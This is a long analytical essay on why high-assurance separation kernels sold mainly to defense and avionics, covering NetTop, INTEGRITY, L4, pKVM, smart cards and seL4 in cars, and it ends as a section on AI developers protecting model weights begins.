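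The profile for general-purpose operating systems differs greatly from the SKPP. sec-certs' *Protection Profile for General Purpose Operating Systems Version 4.3* lists the current requirements, in force since September 2022:

| | SKPP, 2007 | General-purpose profile 4.3, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Listed level | EAL6 | EAL1 |
| Hardware | Vendor supplies evidence | Assumed to be sound |
| Formal policy model | Required | Not required |
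| Covert channel analysis | Required | Not required |
| After certification | Plan for maintaining the rating | Timely security updates |

The newer profile, *Protection Profile for General Purpose Operating Systems*, also covers far more code, including the kernel, its drivers, shared libraries and some applications. The certificates no longer lead with an EAL. sec-certs' *Comparing certificates* shows that the entry for Oracle Linux 9.3, certified in February 2025, names the profile and two add-on packages where an assurance level would once have been.

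In 2022 evaluators also examined INTEGRITY Enterprise OS – Archon Edition as a general-purpose operating system. The product keeps a user's own software separate from a protected operating system on mobile computers. Its certificate expired in May 2024, according to sec-certs. NIAP's virtualization profile is probably the current profile most similar to the SKPP, since it includes requirements for separating virtual machines and for hardware-based isolation.

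The inspector general found serious weaknesses in the current system. A laboratory evaluating two network security products from Ivanti searched for known vulnerabilities in October 2023. In January 2024 Ivanti disclosed two previously unknown flaws, and federal agencies issued emergency directives. The laboratory searched again on 6 February and did limited retesting, but Ivanti disclosed another flaw two days later. NIAP certified both products on 23 February without knowing about this latest flaw, and had not removed them from its list by July 2025.

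Some of this was bad timing, which could have affected an SKPP evaluation as well. But searching public records can't reveal a flaw that nobody has reported. The NSA's specialists had spent months attacking INTEGRITY, and the newer process has no comparable step. The inspector general also criticised NIAP for not requiring tests of a product's core features. *Understanding Policy Letter 12 Core Functionality*, from the testing laboratory atsec, reports that NIAP now requires vendors to claim every profile that matches those features, which would address part of that complaint.

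For some classified data, the NSA combines ordinary products in layers. If each of two encryption products has a 10 percent chance of containing an exploitable flaw, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both have one is 1 percent. Products that share code may share flaws, so the NSA requires different manufacturers, though it has relaxed this rule under certain conditions. NSA's *CSfC Components List* says that vendors must have NIAP certification and agree to fix vulnerabilities promptly. NSA's *Commercial Solutions for Classified* (2017) explains that the components, the overall design and the final connection each need separate approval. This puts the agency's whole-system approach into practice, but encryption layers don't stop programs on a shared processor from leaking data to each other.

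### European replacements

European developers tried to write a new profile for separation kernels. The EURO-MILS project produced Furgel and Saftig's 2016 profile, and a later project, certMILS, drafted another. In *Poll for Separation Kernel (microkernel) CC Protection Profile*, a message to seL4's developers, the organisers asked for early comments on a base profile that all kernel makers could accept, with extra functions in optional modules.

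The SKPP had put requirements for least privilege, hardware and changes to a running system into one document. A modular profile lets the maker of a simple kernel avoid requirements for functions the kernel doesn't have. But two kernels certified under the same base profile may offer quite different protection, so a buyer has to compare the modules, which is the sort of technical work Schell had wanted to spare procurement officers.

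*MILS Community Feedback on the Separation Kernel Protection Profile Draft*, by Schulz, Hohenegger and colleagues, examined how the certMILS draft would work with different kernels. The contributors came from a university, two evaluation companies and SYSGO, the maker of PikeOS. The evaluators and SYSGO understood the practical problems better than most and also stood to gain from a profile that companies would use.

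Vendors in Europe could get certificates at higher levels in the meantime. Germany's federal cybersecurity office certified PikeOS Separation Kernel 5.1.3 at EAL5 in September 2022, according to atsec's *Common Criteria Certificates*. Heiser lists ProvenCore, a small operating system for the protected area of Arm processors, as certified at EAL7 in 2019. Jaenicke claimed on behalf of Green Hills in 2020 that no other operating system had a certificate at EAL6 or above, which ProvenCore's certificate contradicts unless he was excluding such specialised systems.

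The SKPP remains archived in 2026, and a US vendor that wants a high-assurance certificate for a separation kernel has to seek it in Europe. Such a certificate would have limited value in the US, because countries in the international Common Criteria arrangement generally recognise each other's certificates only up to EAL2, and US agencies still have to buy from NIAP's list.

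## The shortage of applications, drivers and willing users

People buy computers to run applications such as spreadsheets, and these depend on a great deal of software that the designers of separation kernels deliberately leave out. Even a kernel with a current certificate therefore can't run them by itself.

### What a separation kernel leaves out

When a user opens a report in a word processor, the program requests the file by name from the operating system. A file system finds it on the disk, and a driver (software that operates one kind of device) reads it. Other parts of the operating system draw the window, read the keyboard and send the pages to a network printer. A program written for Windows makes all these requests through the Windows programming interface and won't run on a system without it.

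Designers of separation kernels leave files, graphics and networking to software inside the partitions, because adding any of them to the kernel would enlarge the trusted computing base (TCB). Someone then has to supply that software.

Drivers are a particular problem. Karger (2005), in *Multi-Level Security Requirements for Hypervisors*, explains that on most computers, devices read and write main memory using absolute addresses. A faulty or hostile driver can therefore make a disk controller copy data into any partition's memory, so every driver has to be part of the TCB. An I/O memory management unit solves much of the problem by restricting each device to the memory assigned to it. Honeywell's SCOMP had one when it received its A1 rating in 1985, but 20 years later other processor makers were only starting to add them.

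Even with this hardware, the driver for a shared device must be trustworthy. If two partitions use one disk, its driver handles data from both and could leak one partition's data to the other. Giving each partition its own disk and network card avoids the problem but loses some of the savings from sharing a computer.

### Writing applications for the kernel

A vendor can try to persuade developers to write applications directly for its kernel. *Separation Kernel*, the software company Galois' summary of a government-funded research project, calls both the development cost and the per-unit cost of such applications "prohibitive". The per-unit cost recurs with every system deployed, so reducing the development cost alone would not be enough. Galois gives no figures, and the government was paying it to solve the problem it describes.

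Galois proposed that developers first build and demonstrate their applications in an inexpensive Linux environment that imitates a separation kernel. They could then put off choosing a kernel, and kernel vendors would have to compete on price and features. But someone still has to port the finished application to the real kernel.

The cost per user of adapting an application depends as much on the number of users as on the difficulty of the work. A hypothetical $1 million adaptation would cost $10,000 per user on a secure system with 100 users, but one cent per user on Windows with 100 million. Developers wait for a secure system to attract users, which it can't easily do without applications. LOCK's developers tried to solve this problem by writing their Unix layer themselves.

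Multics largely avoided the shortage of applications. Karger (2002) says applications worked better with its security enhancements than with those of later systems because Honeywell shipped the enhancements to every customer in the standard product. Other vendors sold security-enhanced versions separately, so developers could presumably ignore them. A separation kernel is even easier to ignore because it doesn't resemble the standard product at all.

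### Running Windows in a partition

The other solution is to run an ordinary operating system as a "guest" inside a partition, as DEC had done with its VAX kernel. Green Hills offered this on PCs with INTEGRITY Workstation, which could run unmodified copies of Windows, Linux and Solaris, according to Electronic Specifier's *INTEGRITY Workstation support for Intel Virtualization Technology announced by Green Hills*. The customer immediately gets thousands of applications, along with the file systems and programming interfaces they need.

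However, the kernel then protects less of what the customer cares about. If an accounting firm uses one Windows partition for client files and another for web browsing, the kernel keeps an attacker who takes over the browser out of the client files. But if an employee opens a malicious attachment in the client partition, the attacker can read every file there even though the kernel has worked perfectly, because protection within a partition depends on Windows.

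In Electronic Specifier's *Green Hills Software announces support plans for 2nd generation Intel Core processor*, Green Hills says that by hosting Windows as a guest, INTEGRITY can run more applications than any other platform while keeping the highest level of security for critical components. The claim is reasonable for components outside Windows, but the customer's documents will usually be inside it.

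Guest operating systems are most useful when the critical function, such as encryption, is small enough to run outside them. On a normal laptop, the encryption program runs on Windows, so malware that controls Windows can bypass it. If the program has its own partition between Windows and the network, the malware can still send data, but only through the encryption program.

### NetTop

The encryption design comes from NetTop, an NSA workstation that tested how much assurance government users would give up for familiar software. Meushaw and Simard, in *NetTop Eight Years Later*, describe how it began in 1999, when the agency's senior advisory board warned that commercial products dominated the government's most sensitive systems and demanded a solution within a year. (Both men helped invent NetTop, but they are frank about what went wrong.)

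Their team combined virtual machine software from VMware, then a start-up, with SELinux, the NSA's version of Linux with mandatory access control. Each virtual machine could run Windows at one classification level and connect to the network for that level. To reduce the risk from Linux, the team allowed it to run only VMware, gave it no user accounts and made it unreachable from any network.

The NSA had several reasons for choosing these products over a high-assurance kernel. High-assurance systems had few applications and worked poorly with other systems, and earlier attempts to run Microsoft software on secure operating systems such as Trusted Solaris had been too slow or too hard to use. Users also refused to pay extra for assurance. Meushaw and Simard add that MILS technology couldn't host Windows. That may have been true in 2000, but it was out of date when they published in 2008, because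 Green Hills Software (2009) says it first deployed its virtualization product in 2003. The NSA talked to several high-assurance vendors about moving NetTop onto their systems, but the vendors worried about the effect on their existing products.

NetTop's assurance came mostly from failed attacks. Seven NSA evaluators spent ten weeks trying to break out of a virtual machine. They crashed one, but the other virtual machines and the host kept running. In 2001, 15 trainee analysts attacked a networked version for 12 weeks and had to ask for looser settings to get started. Neither group found a fatal flaw. Anderson had warned in 1972 that failed attacks prove little, and Karger objected to the NSA calling NetTop high assurance. He thought Linux was so complex that it would probably never qualify without major reimplementation.

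The trainees thought NetTop was good enough to separate neighbouring levels, such as Top Secret and Secret, but were reluctant to recommend it for machines also connected to unclassified networks. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US Central Command needed access to so many coalition networks that it was running out of space and power for the equipment. The NSA hurried NetTop into service there, where it gave users access to six networks from one machine.

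Users liked NetTop, but the support staff were less enthusiastic, partly because the NSA had not arranged round-the-clock help. When Windows crashed in one virtual machine, an experienced operator pressed the computer's reset button out of habit and restarted all the others too. Formal approval came more than three and a half years after the project started and covered only the separation of Top Secret from Secret. Intelligence agencies then required another accreditation.

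By 2008 government agencies were using several thousand NetTops. The NSA had licensed the design to Hewlett-Packard and Trusted Computer Solutions, hoping for a large commercial market that would bring down the government's costs. But both companies found their customers in defense and intelligence and made much of their money from services, so they had little reason to cut prices. Meushaw and Simard can't say whether businesses were uninterested or the marketing was poor.

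NetTop's commercial failure suggests that a lack of applications is not a complete explanation. It ran Windows and did not need an EAL6 certificate, yet businesses didn't buy it. They were buying virtual machines, as VMware's dramatic growth shows. Most of them presumably didn't have several computers on each desk, connected to networks that had to stay separate.

### The High Assurance Platform

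In Washington Technology's *Secret sharers gain security, time* (2008), Simard said that the NSA's next project, the High Assurance Platform, "essentially became NetTop on a modern platform". General Dynamics built the first release under an initial $17.3 million contract, and IBM received $9.4 million to help develop the second. VMware (2007) announced that General Dynamics had again chosen its software.

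The goals of the NSA's High Assurance Platform included running existing applications, supporting common peripherals, and using commercial hardware and software wherever possible (Dobry, *High Assurance Platform (HAP) High Assurance Challenges*, 2009). The NSA's *High Assurance Platform Program* says that security "must not overly constrain usability and manageability". Simard hoped to sell the platform through companies such as Dell and Hewlett-Packard, and specialists quoted in Route Fifty's *NSA to offer a secure platform* (2008) expected private companies and eventually households to use it.

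Customers could buy the first release through Dell by August 2009. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *General Dynamics to Deliver First High Assurance Platform-compliant Workstation on a Dell*, General Dynamics intended its workstation for government users doing classified work. The workstation separated single-level environments. Dobry planned the harder functions for the third release, including hardware isolation of drivers, movement of data between levels, and support for everything from Unclassified to Top Secret on one machine.

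By July 2011, NSA's *High Assurance Platform Program* described the project mainly as a successful demonstration of "trusted computing", which uses hardware to record what software a machine has started so that other machines can check for tampering. This can reveal changes to the virtual machine software, but it gives no evidence that the original was free of flaws. The NSA said commercial workstations based on the work were available, but did not say how many businesses had bought them.

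The commodity approach found a larger market inside government. In 2010 the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) began working with Intel and Citrix on SecureView, which uses a modified version of Citrix's XenClient. AFRL's *SecureView Overview* (2015) calls it a MILS workstation, although it runs on a commercial virtual machine monitor. Edwards Air Force Base's *AFMC Command News* later reported more than 16,000 users across the federal government, and AFRL says some sites have over 30 security domains on one workstation.

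Honeywell had sold fewer than 30 of its original SCOMP machines. Several people could share a SCOMP, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the difference is still very large. It suggests many government users did want several classification levels on one computer, provided they could keep their usual software. Their agencies accepted much weaker evidence of security than A1 or EAL6 requires, so SecureView's success is little evidence of demand for high assurance itself.

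### INTEGRITY Global Security

Green Hills tried to sell both the applications and the assurance. On 17 November 2008, the day before the ceremony for its EAL6+ certificate, Green Hills Software (2008) announced a subsidiary called INTEGRITY Global Security to offer safe web browsing on company PCs, protect databases and online payments, and secure the control systems of critical infrastructure.

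The NSA had also asked Green Hills to find a way to consolidate several secure computers into one, according to Sorrells, an executive quoted by Fein in Defense Daily. Sorrells nevertheless described the subsidiary as "all about the enterprise", meaning large organisations' ordinary computing.

The subsidiary's best-documented deal was a February 2010 alliance with Dell to secure desktop computers for federal agencies, reported in socalTECH's *INTEGRITY Global Security Links With Dell* (2010). Electronic Specifier's *Green Hills Software announces end of embedded industry recession* carried the parent company's claim of a "strong entrance into the enterprise market", but the example was Dell selling INTEGRITY-178B to "government enterprises". None of these announcements names a bank, retailer or other private company that bought the product.

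Green Hills was already turning to other markets in September 2009, when it made a new commitment to virtualization for embedded devices in industries such as cars, medical equipment and industrial controls. Ansys, a partner, now describes the company in *Green Hills Software* as a vendor of embedded development products and doesn't mention the subsidiary.

It isn't clear when the subsidiary stopped trading under its own name, or whether it was ever profitable. Evaluators examined an INTEGRITY Enterprise OS in 2022, which suggests that some of the work on ordinary computers survived. But the attempt to sell a certified separation kernel to private businesses seems to have failed, or at least to have left no visible commercial customers.

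The reason for the subsidiary's failure is harder to establish. INTEGRITY could run Windows, so customers could have kept their applications. But they would also have needed support for their particular PCs and devices, and the certificate covered only an embedded board. The subsidiary also opened during a recession, when many companies were cutting their budgets. Its failure is therefore weaker evidence about business demand than the failure of NetTop, which lasted longer and through better years.

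### Users and label rules

Some secure systems had applications and still annoyed the people who used them. ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system the Pentagon used during the Vietnam War, gave each new file the highest classification of anything its author had opened in that session. It also restricted the new file to people who were allowed to see every file the author had opened. Schaefer, who worked on the system, recalls that users often created or changed a file, closed it, and then found they couldn't open it again.

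The Military Message Experiment tested similar rules on e-mail. From 1977 to 1979, staff at the US Pacific command's headquarters in Hawaii handled real messages on a system called SIGMA. SIGMA ran on an insecure operating system, but its designers made it behave towards users as if a security kernel were enforcing the classification rules (Wilson, Goodwin and Bersoff, *Military Message Experiment*, 1982).

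An early design followed the rules strictly, so no program could write to a lower level. An officer sending an unclassified answer to a Secret message could not use automatic reply, because it would have copied the subject and addressees from the Secret message into the answer. Users said this was unacceptable, so the designers added a trusted process that could copy information downward after the user pressed a confirmation key.

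Lipner's verdict that such a system was "almost unusable" came from this Navy trial. Wilson and colleagues call the restrictions in the version that officers used "tolerable" and say that security did not make the system less useful or convenient. The two verdicts are compatible if Lipner means the strict rules. The designers made e-mail usable by allowing exceptions, a remedy that Rushby had criticised in other systems.

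The experiment also showed a weakness in relying on users to supervise those exceptions. Few users understood the security model, so many saw the confirmation keys as a nuisance. Users who press a key without knowing its purpose are unlikely to check much, but the keys still limited how much a malicious program could release unnoticed. The users worked in a controlled Top Secret area, which made them less alert to security than people who regularly deal with uncleared visitors. Users elsewhere might have judged the restrictions differently.

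Small delays can matter as much as confusing rules. In 1996 the Pentagon was introducing the Defense Message System (DMS), which applied the same security steps to every message, including the 90 percent of its e-mail that was routine and unclassified. In *DMS is facing revolt by its intended users* (Route Fifty, 1996), one official said he received about one formal military message and at least 100 e-mails a day. An extra ten seconds for each e-mail would take him nearly 17 minutes a day, even though most of the information needed no protection.

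Senior managers at the evaluation center, which promoted secure products, would not use Multics. They also resisted Windows NT, which had only a C2 rating. NT had a far more familiar interface and no classification rules to confuse them, so such rules can't explain all of the resistance. Some managers may have seen no reason to change systems.

### Single-level partitions

Supporters of MILS have a good answer to much of this. If each partition holds data at only one level, the software inside it needs no labels. A user can open, edit and save files in an ordinary copy of Windows without any of them ending up with an unexpected classification. NetTop's reception at Central Command supports this argument, since the complaints came mainly from the people who maintained the system.

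The difficulty returns when users need to move information between partitions. Karger predicted that NetTop users would want to do this "almost immediately" and become frustrated when they couldn't. In his example, an intelligence analyst learns from a spy's report that the enemy will attack at dawn, and must quickly warn troops who aren't allowed to know the source. If the analyst's machine only isolates its partitions, the analyst has to send the warning some other way.

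Moving data upward is a problem too. An analyst working at Secret often needs unclassified maps or reference files. A multilevel system can let the analyst read the original, but strictly isolated partitions need separate copies, which take up space and go out of date. A one-way connection could deliver updates, but most network protocols need acknowledgements, which would flow downward and so are forbidden, like the "wait" signal in Rushby's sensor example. The sender therefore needs a trusted intermediary with enough storage to accept data even when the receiver isn't ready.

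Karger's criticism applies most directly to NetTop, because the NSA had approved it on the condition that no data moved between levels. A MILS design can include an approved route through a trusted filter, but someone has to write and verify a filter for each kind of data. The officer in Hawaii who wanted to send an unclassified reply would still have to use a trusted program to copy the subject and addressees or retype them in another window.

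How serious this is depends on how often people move data. SecureView's growth suggests that many government users are happy with separate windows, at least when the alternative is a separate computer for each network. Users who constantly combine information from several levels get less from partitions. For them, Karger recommends a secure file store that high-level partitions can read and low-level partitions can both read and write. He had helped build such a store into DEC's VAX kernel. It would make sharing much easier but put a file system back into the TCB.

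## Why defense and avionics paid, and where separation spread further

A flight control computer runs a few programs that the manufacturer supplies and rarely replaces, so aircraft largely avoid the shortage of applications that hurt secure workstations. Unlike most businesses, aircraft makers also had reasons to pay for assurance evidence, although many of those reasons concerned safety more than secrecy.

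### What aircraft customers had in common

INTEGRITY-178B's first customer was the avionics company Rockwell Collins, which received the kernel in 2001 and used it in the system that manages the avionics and displays on the Sikorsky S-92 helicopter. Green Hills had by then spent four years preparing evidence for DO-178B Level A, the level for software whose failure could be catastrophic, according to Green Hills Software (2011).

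The S-92 could not carry passengers until aviation regulators approved it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies an operating system only as part of the larger system that contains it (Jaenicke and Edwards, 2020, *Cyber security robustness of an embedded computing system*). Rockwell Collins therefore had to buy or produce evidence for the kernel as part of its own system. An aircraft maker can't drop an FAA requirement because of its price, as a government agency could with an Orange Book requirement.

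Some military buyers answer to a similar authority. In 2018 the US office responsible for systems that pass data between classification levels published stricter standards called "Raise the Bar". According to Green Hills Software, Collins Aerospace met them with TCTS Inc. II, an air combat training system that runs a newer INTEGRITY kernel.

Aircraft also stay in service for a long time, so even a certificate that is slow to obtain can be worth getting. Green Hills lists the B-2 bomber, which first flew in 1989, and the Boeing 757, which went out of production in 2004, among the aircraft that use its kernel.

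Merging computers is worth more on an aircraft than in an office such as Central Command's, where it would mainly free desk space. On a fighter such as the F-35, every separate computer needs its own housing, cooling, power supply and cables. To use invented figures, replacing four 8 kg, 100-watt computers with one 12 kg, 200-watt computer would save 20 kg and 200 watts on every flight.

Partitions can reduce the cost of evidence too. If a developer can't show that programs on a shared processor are isolated from each other, all of them have to meet the DO-178 level of the most critical one. Suppose a computer runs 20,000 lines of flight-critical code and 200,000 lines of maintenance logging, and evidence costs $100 a line at Level A and $20 at a low level. Without trustworthy partitions, the evidence would cost $22 million. With them it would cost $6 million, so the developer would save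 money if the kernel and its evidence cost less than $16 million. Lynx, which makes a competing separation kernel, advertises this benefit first, calling its product the simplest path to the highest DO-178C level for systems that mix critical and less critical software.

The kernel's price also matters less when the machine it runs on is expensive. Spending $290,000 per unit on assurance evidence would be absurd for a PC, but it is less than half a percent of the price of an $80 million fighter.

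### How much of the demand was for security

By March 2011, Green Hills had completed "over fifty-seven" deliveries of INTEGRITY-178B on more than 30 processors, by its own count. The company describes them as compliant with DO-178B Level A "and/or" the NSA's SKPP, so the total doesn't show how many customers wanted security evidence. A delivery probably means a kernel and its documents for one programme, and that programme might install the kernel on one aircraft or hundreds.

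The public record suggests most of the deliveries were for safety. NIAP had certified the kernel twice by then, and Green Hills had announced five more approvals on other processors in 2009. If the total includes all seven, they make up about one delivery in eight. Some military programmes may have received SKPP evidence without a public approval, so the security share could be higher.

The dates support the same conclusion. The kernel entered the market in 2001, six years before the SKPP existed, and its customers included makers of airliners such as the Boeing 737 and 787 and the Airbus A380. An airliner's display computer needs DO-178 evidence even if it has no security requirements.

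Without DO-178, civil aircraft makers would still have wanted partitions, because merging computers saves weight. They would also have tested their software carefully, since a crash can ruin a manufacturer. But they could have decided for themselves how much evidence was enough. Few would probably have paid an outside vendor for four years of documents, so most of the civil market for high-assurance kernels would probably have disappeared.

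INTEGRITY's security evaluators reused its flight safety documents, and Green Hills now maintains one body of evidence for both safety and security. Work done for DO-178 certification therefore seems to have subsidised the security product. Without the avionics market, military customers would still have wanted security evidence, but they would have had to fund the kernel alone.

An aircraft manufacturer that buys a separation kernel to meet DO-178, the safety standard for airborne software, is not buying security assurance. The market for evidence that a product can resist attackers was mostly defense and intelligence, which narrows the claim that high-assurance separation stayed confined to defense and avionics.

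### L4 kernels in phones

L4 is a family of very small kernels that includes seL4. One unverified L4 kernel has been in far more devices than any certified separation kernel. In 2004 the chip maker Qualcomm had two problems that such a kernel could solve. Its modem software and the operating system tied to it had millions of lines of code running in one unprotected block of memory, which made bugs extremely hard to trace. Motorola also wanted to run Linux on Qualcomm's chips, and Qualcomm wanted to keep its own code separate from Linux and Linux's open-source licence.

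microkerneldude's *OK Labs Story (1)* (2014), a blog post by Gernot Heiser, whose group supplied the kernel, lists Qualcomm's requirements. The kernel had to support Linux in a virtual machine, run the modem software efficiently and work on ARM processors. Security evidence is not on the list, and nobody claimed that the kernel was even ready for production. The first phones with it went on sale in Japan in late 2006.

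NICTA, the Australian research organisation behind the kernel, counted more than 700 million devices using it by 2010. General Dynamics, which now sells it as OKL4, claims over two billion. Both figures come from suppliers, but the market would be very large even if they were greatly exaggerated. Qualcomm paid for isolation and for engineers to make it work, though no outside authority required it to buy either.

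Apple made a similar choice for the Secure Enclave, a separate processor that protects encryption keys and fingerprint or face data. Its firmware uses Apple's customised version of L4. Every iPhone since the 5s of 2013 has a Secure Enclave, so Apple has presumably shipped more than a billion. According to *Beyond XNU*, a 2026 talk at the RECON security conference, Apple now also runs a separate L4-type kernel on its main chips to isolate sensitive services from the ordinary operating system.

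Apple does buy certificates where payment rules give it a reason to. European law requires banks to use strong customer authentication, and Apple hires laboratories to show that Apple Pay supports it. Those certificates are only at EAL2+ and cover the authentication and payment process, so they are not evidence that Apple chose L4 for its assurance. Apple's engineers may have strong private evidence about the kernel, since they can read and test all of its code.

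### Android's protected KVM

Google's protected KVM (pKVM) is a better counterexample. This hypervisor (a kernel for running virtual machines) isolates sensitive work on Android phones from the main operating system. In August 2025 it received a Level 5 certificate, the highest under SESIP, a certification scheme for connected devices.

Google's *Android’s pKVM Becomes First Globally Certified Software* explains that Level 5 includes AVA_VAN.5, the most demanding attack testing in the Common Criteria. EAL6 and EAL7 also require AVA_VAN.5. The laboratory built special tools to analyze the kernel, according to DEKRA's *Strengthening Digital Trust for IoT Devices* (2025).

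The certificate still falls short of the SKPP's requirements. DEKRA evaluated only software, so the result depends on assumptions about each phone maker's chip, and neither announcement mentions a formal proof. pKVM doesn't qualify under a strict definition of high assurance that counts only A1, EAL6, EAL7 or a machine-checked proof. But a commercial company did pay for independent evidence that its isolation could resist well-funded attackers.

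No regulator seems to have required this, but Google says it will require Android manufacturers to use isolation of the same standard for various security functions. That gives Google a role similar to the FAA's, because manufacturers will have to comply to sell Android phones. Google doesn't say how many phones already use pKVM, so the certificate's reach is uncertain.

Dave Kleidermacher, the Google vice-president responsible for Android security, was chief technology officer of Green Hills when it certified INTEGRITY-178B. At Green Hills he had to persuade customers to buy a high-assurance kernel, but Google can require one as a condition of using its platform.

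### Smart cards

The chips in bank cards and passports are the best evidence that high assurance can sell in large numbers. jtsec's *CC Statistics 2024* counts 382 products certified under the Common Criteria that year, including 75 at EAL5, 49 at EAL6 and one at EAL7. Eighty products used the protection profile for smart card chips. *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) found that smart cards made up 72 percent of active certificates at EAL4 or above as of late 2023.

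The buyers want evidence as well as isolation. Japan's Digital Agency, for example, wrote its own profile for the software behind the country's digital identity cards. IPA's *Certification Report* (2026) gives the required level as EAL4 with AVA_VAN.5 and other additions. Payment networks run their own approval schemes. A bank has good reason to accept the requirements because it may have to cover the losses if criminals copy its cards.

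High sales volume makes the evidence cheap per unit. Most Common Criteria evaluations cost hundreds of thousands of euros, according to Janovsky and colleagues. Manufacturers shipped 2.94 billion payment cards in 2025, according to ABI Research's *Smart card shipments to reach 8.46 billion by 2030*. A €500,000 evaluation spread over 50 million cards would add one cent to the cost of each.

The industry also found a way to reuse certificates. In a "composite" evaluation, the laboratory evaluates the chip first, then uses those results to evaluate the software that runs on it. About 62 percent of certified smart card products reuse another certified component, compared with under 3 percent of products unrelated to smart cards. Composite evaluation addresses much of the NSA's objection to certifying kernels separately, because the final certificate covers the chip and software together.

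Reuse also spreads mistakes. A certified Infineon chip had an encryption library containing ROCA, a flaw that let attackers work out some private keys from their public keys. Janovsky and colleagues found 77 other certified products that depended on that chip, directly or through another product.

Smart cards are only a partial counterexample to the claim that high-assurance separation stayed confined to defense and avionics. Some cards keep several applications apart, but buyers mainly want a chip that protects its keys from someone who has the card and can probe it. The cards show that commercial buyers sometimes pay for high assurance, but not that the same buyers would pay for a certified kernel on a larger computer.

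### seL4 in cars

The Chinese carmaker NIO uses seL4 in the ONVO L60, a family car that went into mass production in September 2024. *seL4 in Software-defined Vehicles* (Qu, 2024) describes the system, SkyOS-M, which at that point handled only body control. The team began with two or three people in 2021 and grew to about 40, because seL4 has no file system, network software or drivers of its own.

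ONVO delivered its 200,000th vehicle on 8 October 2026 (Sia, 2026, *ONVO hits delivery milestone of 200,000 vehicles*). The L60 alone accounts for more than 120,000 deliveries (Jakobi, *Nio Onvo L60 knackt Marke von 120.000 Auslieferungen*). Qu's larger figure of over 600,000 vehicles covers the whole SkyOS family, which includes kernels unrelated to seL4.

NIO cared about the evidence, since Qu cites seL4's formal verification as a reason for using the kernel. But the proofs come free with the open-source kernel, and no regulator seems to have demanded them. Qu's slides, from a month after the car entered production, list safety certification of the core services as future work. DO-178 would not allow that order of events for critical software on an airliner.

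The proofs also cover only part of what NIO installed. Shen, Elkaduwe and Swamy (2024), in *Bridging Academia and Industry*, report that SkyOS-M itself had no formal verification. Their tests found about 3,000 defects. Only two were in the kernel, both in unverified code for coordinating several processor cores. seL4's proofs apply only to single-core configurations, so NIO was apparently running the kernel in an unverified configuration.

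Still, two kernel defects is a good result. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per 1,000 lines, or 10 to 36 in a kernel of seL4's size. The comparison is rough because other users had been finding and fixing bugs in seL4 for years before NIO's tests.

NIO is probably the clearest exception to the rule that separation products stayed in defense and avionics. It chose seL4, a kernel capable of separation, partly for its machine-checked proof, and sold it to ordinary consumers. But NIO had expertise that few companies have, because one of its engineers, Elkaduwe, had helped write the original paper on seL4's proof. Heiser says that most successful seL4 projects either worked closely with the kernel's creators or hired several graduates of their university, and that the shortage of such people has held back adoption.

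Other civilian uses are closer to the traditional market. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 is used across a wide range of sectors* describes a voice system for air traffic and maritime controllers. The system's maker chose seL4 to keep functions separate and the service running around the clock.

### Quality that buyers can't see

Economists have a general explanation for why markets might pay too little for assurance. George Akerlof described it in 1970 using second-hand cars. If buyers can't tell good cars from bad, they won't pay what a good one is worth, so sellers of good cars withdraw.

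The argument carries over to kernels because a strong one and a weak one look alike in use. Let $q$ be the share of kernels that are strong, and let $V_s$ and $V_w$ be what a strong and a weak kernel are worth to the buyer. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average:

$$p = qV_s + (1-q)V_w$$

Suppose a strong kernel is worth $100 and a weak one $40, and half the kernels on the market are strong. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay $70, the average value. If a strong kernel costs $80 a copy to supply, its vendors lose money and leave, and the price then falls to $40. They could stay only if at least two-thirds of the kernels were strong.

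A certificate is meant to solve this by letting buyers see the difference. INTEGRITY-178B received one in 2008, yet no private company is known to have bought the kernel because of it. This is only weak evidence against the argument, because the certificate didn't cover office PCs. Buyers may also have understood the difference and not valued it. A company that loses its customers' data bears only part of the harm, so it may reasonably pay less for protection than the data is worth to everyone affected.

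The argument is even weaker for a company that owns a platform. Apple can examine a kernel's code, and it faces lost sales and expensive repairs if attackers break the Secure Enclave. If $10 million of assurance work covers 200 million phones, it costs five cents a phone and pays for itself if it prevents more than five cents of expected loss on each. Apple can make that decision without persuading customers that the kernel is better.

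Google's position differs from Apple's because other companies build most Android phones, and app developers have to rely on isolation they didn't inspect. Google complains that critical apps are hard to build because many existing isolation systems have no certificate or only a low-assurance one. This may explain why Google wanted an outside certificate for pKVM while Apple has gone without one for its kernel.

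Platform owners still base their decisions on their own losses, and a user whose private messages leak may suffer far more than the phone maker does. Their choices may also do little to help independent kernel vendors. Open Kernel Labs, formed to sell L4 to phone makers, based its plan on reaching 20 percent of more than a billion phones a year at $1 each. Heiser, one of its founders, says in another microkerneldude post that nobody ever justified those figures.

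### Conditions that the successes share

Comparing the successes with two earlier failures shows which conditions mattered:

| Case | Who could refuse approval | What the kernel or chip runs | Who paid for the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Aviation regulators, and security agencies for some military systems | Fixed avionics programs | Aircraft programmes and the military |
| Smart cards | Payment networks and governments | A few small applications | Card and chip makers, across billions of cards |
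| Android's pKVM | Google | Isolated phone services | Google |
| ONVO cars | Nobody, as far as seL4's proof is concerned | Body control | Mostly public research funders |
| L4 in phones | Nobody | Modem software or key protection | No public evidence |
| DEC's VAX kernel | Agencies that often waived their own rules | General-purpose computing | DEC |
| INTEGRITY on office PCs | Nobody for private companies | Windows and its applications | Nobody, for PC hardware |

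Isolation spread wherever it solved an engineering problem, such as tracing modem bugs or saving weight. Independent evidence spread when someone with the power to refuse approval required it, or when it came free with the kernel, as it did for NIO. In every successful case, the protected function was also narrow enough for one company to decide what would run there, and success did not depend on persuading the public to give up familiar software.

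Card makers kept the cost of evidence manageable by spreading it over huge volumes, aircraft makers by reusing the evidence across expensive machines, and NIO by using evidence inherited from publicly funded research. A large market therefore helps but isn't essential.

An authority's demand also works better when several suppliers can meet it. Four companies shared 74 percent of secure-chip revenue in the first half of 2025, according to ABI Research, and Green Hills and Lynx both sell kernels with DO-178 evidence. Only Green Hills offered a kernel with an SKPP certificate, so a buyer who insisted on one risked the objection that had defeated the Air Force's B2 requirement.

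## Whether AI developers would adopt such architectures

AI developers look like better customers for high assurance than the banks and offices that turned it down. They choose what runs on the machines that hold their models, and a single theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, could cost a developer billions of dollars. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it.

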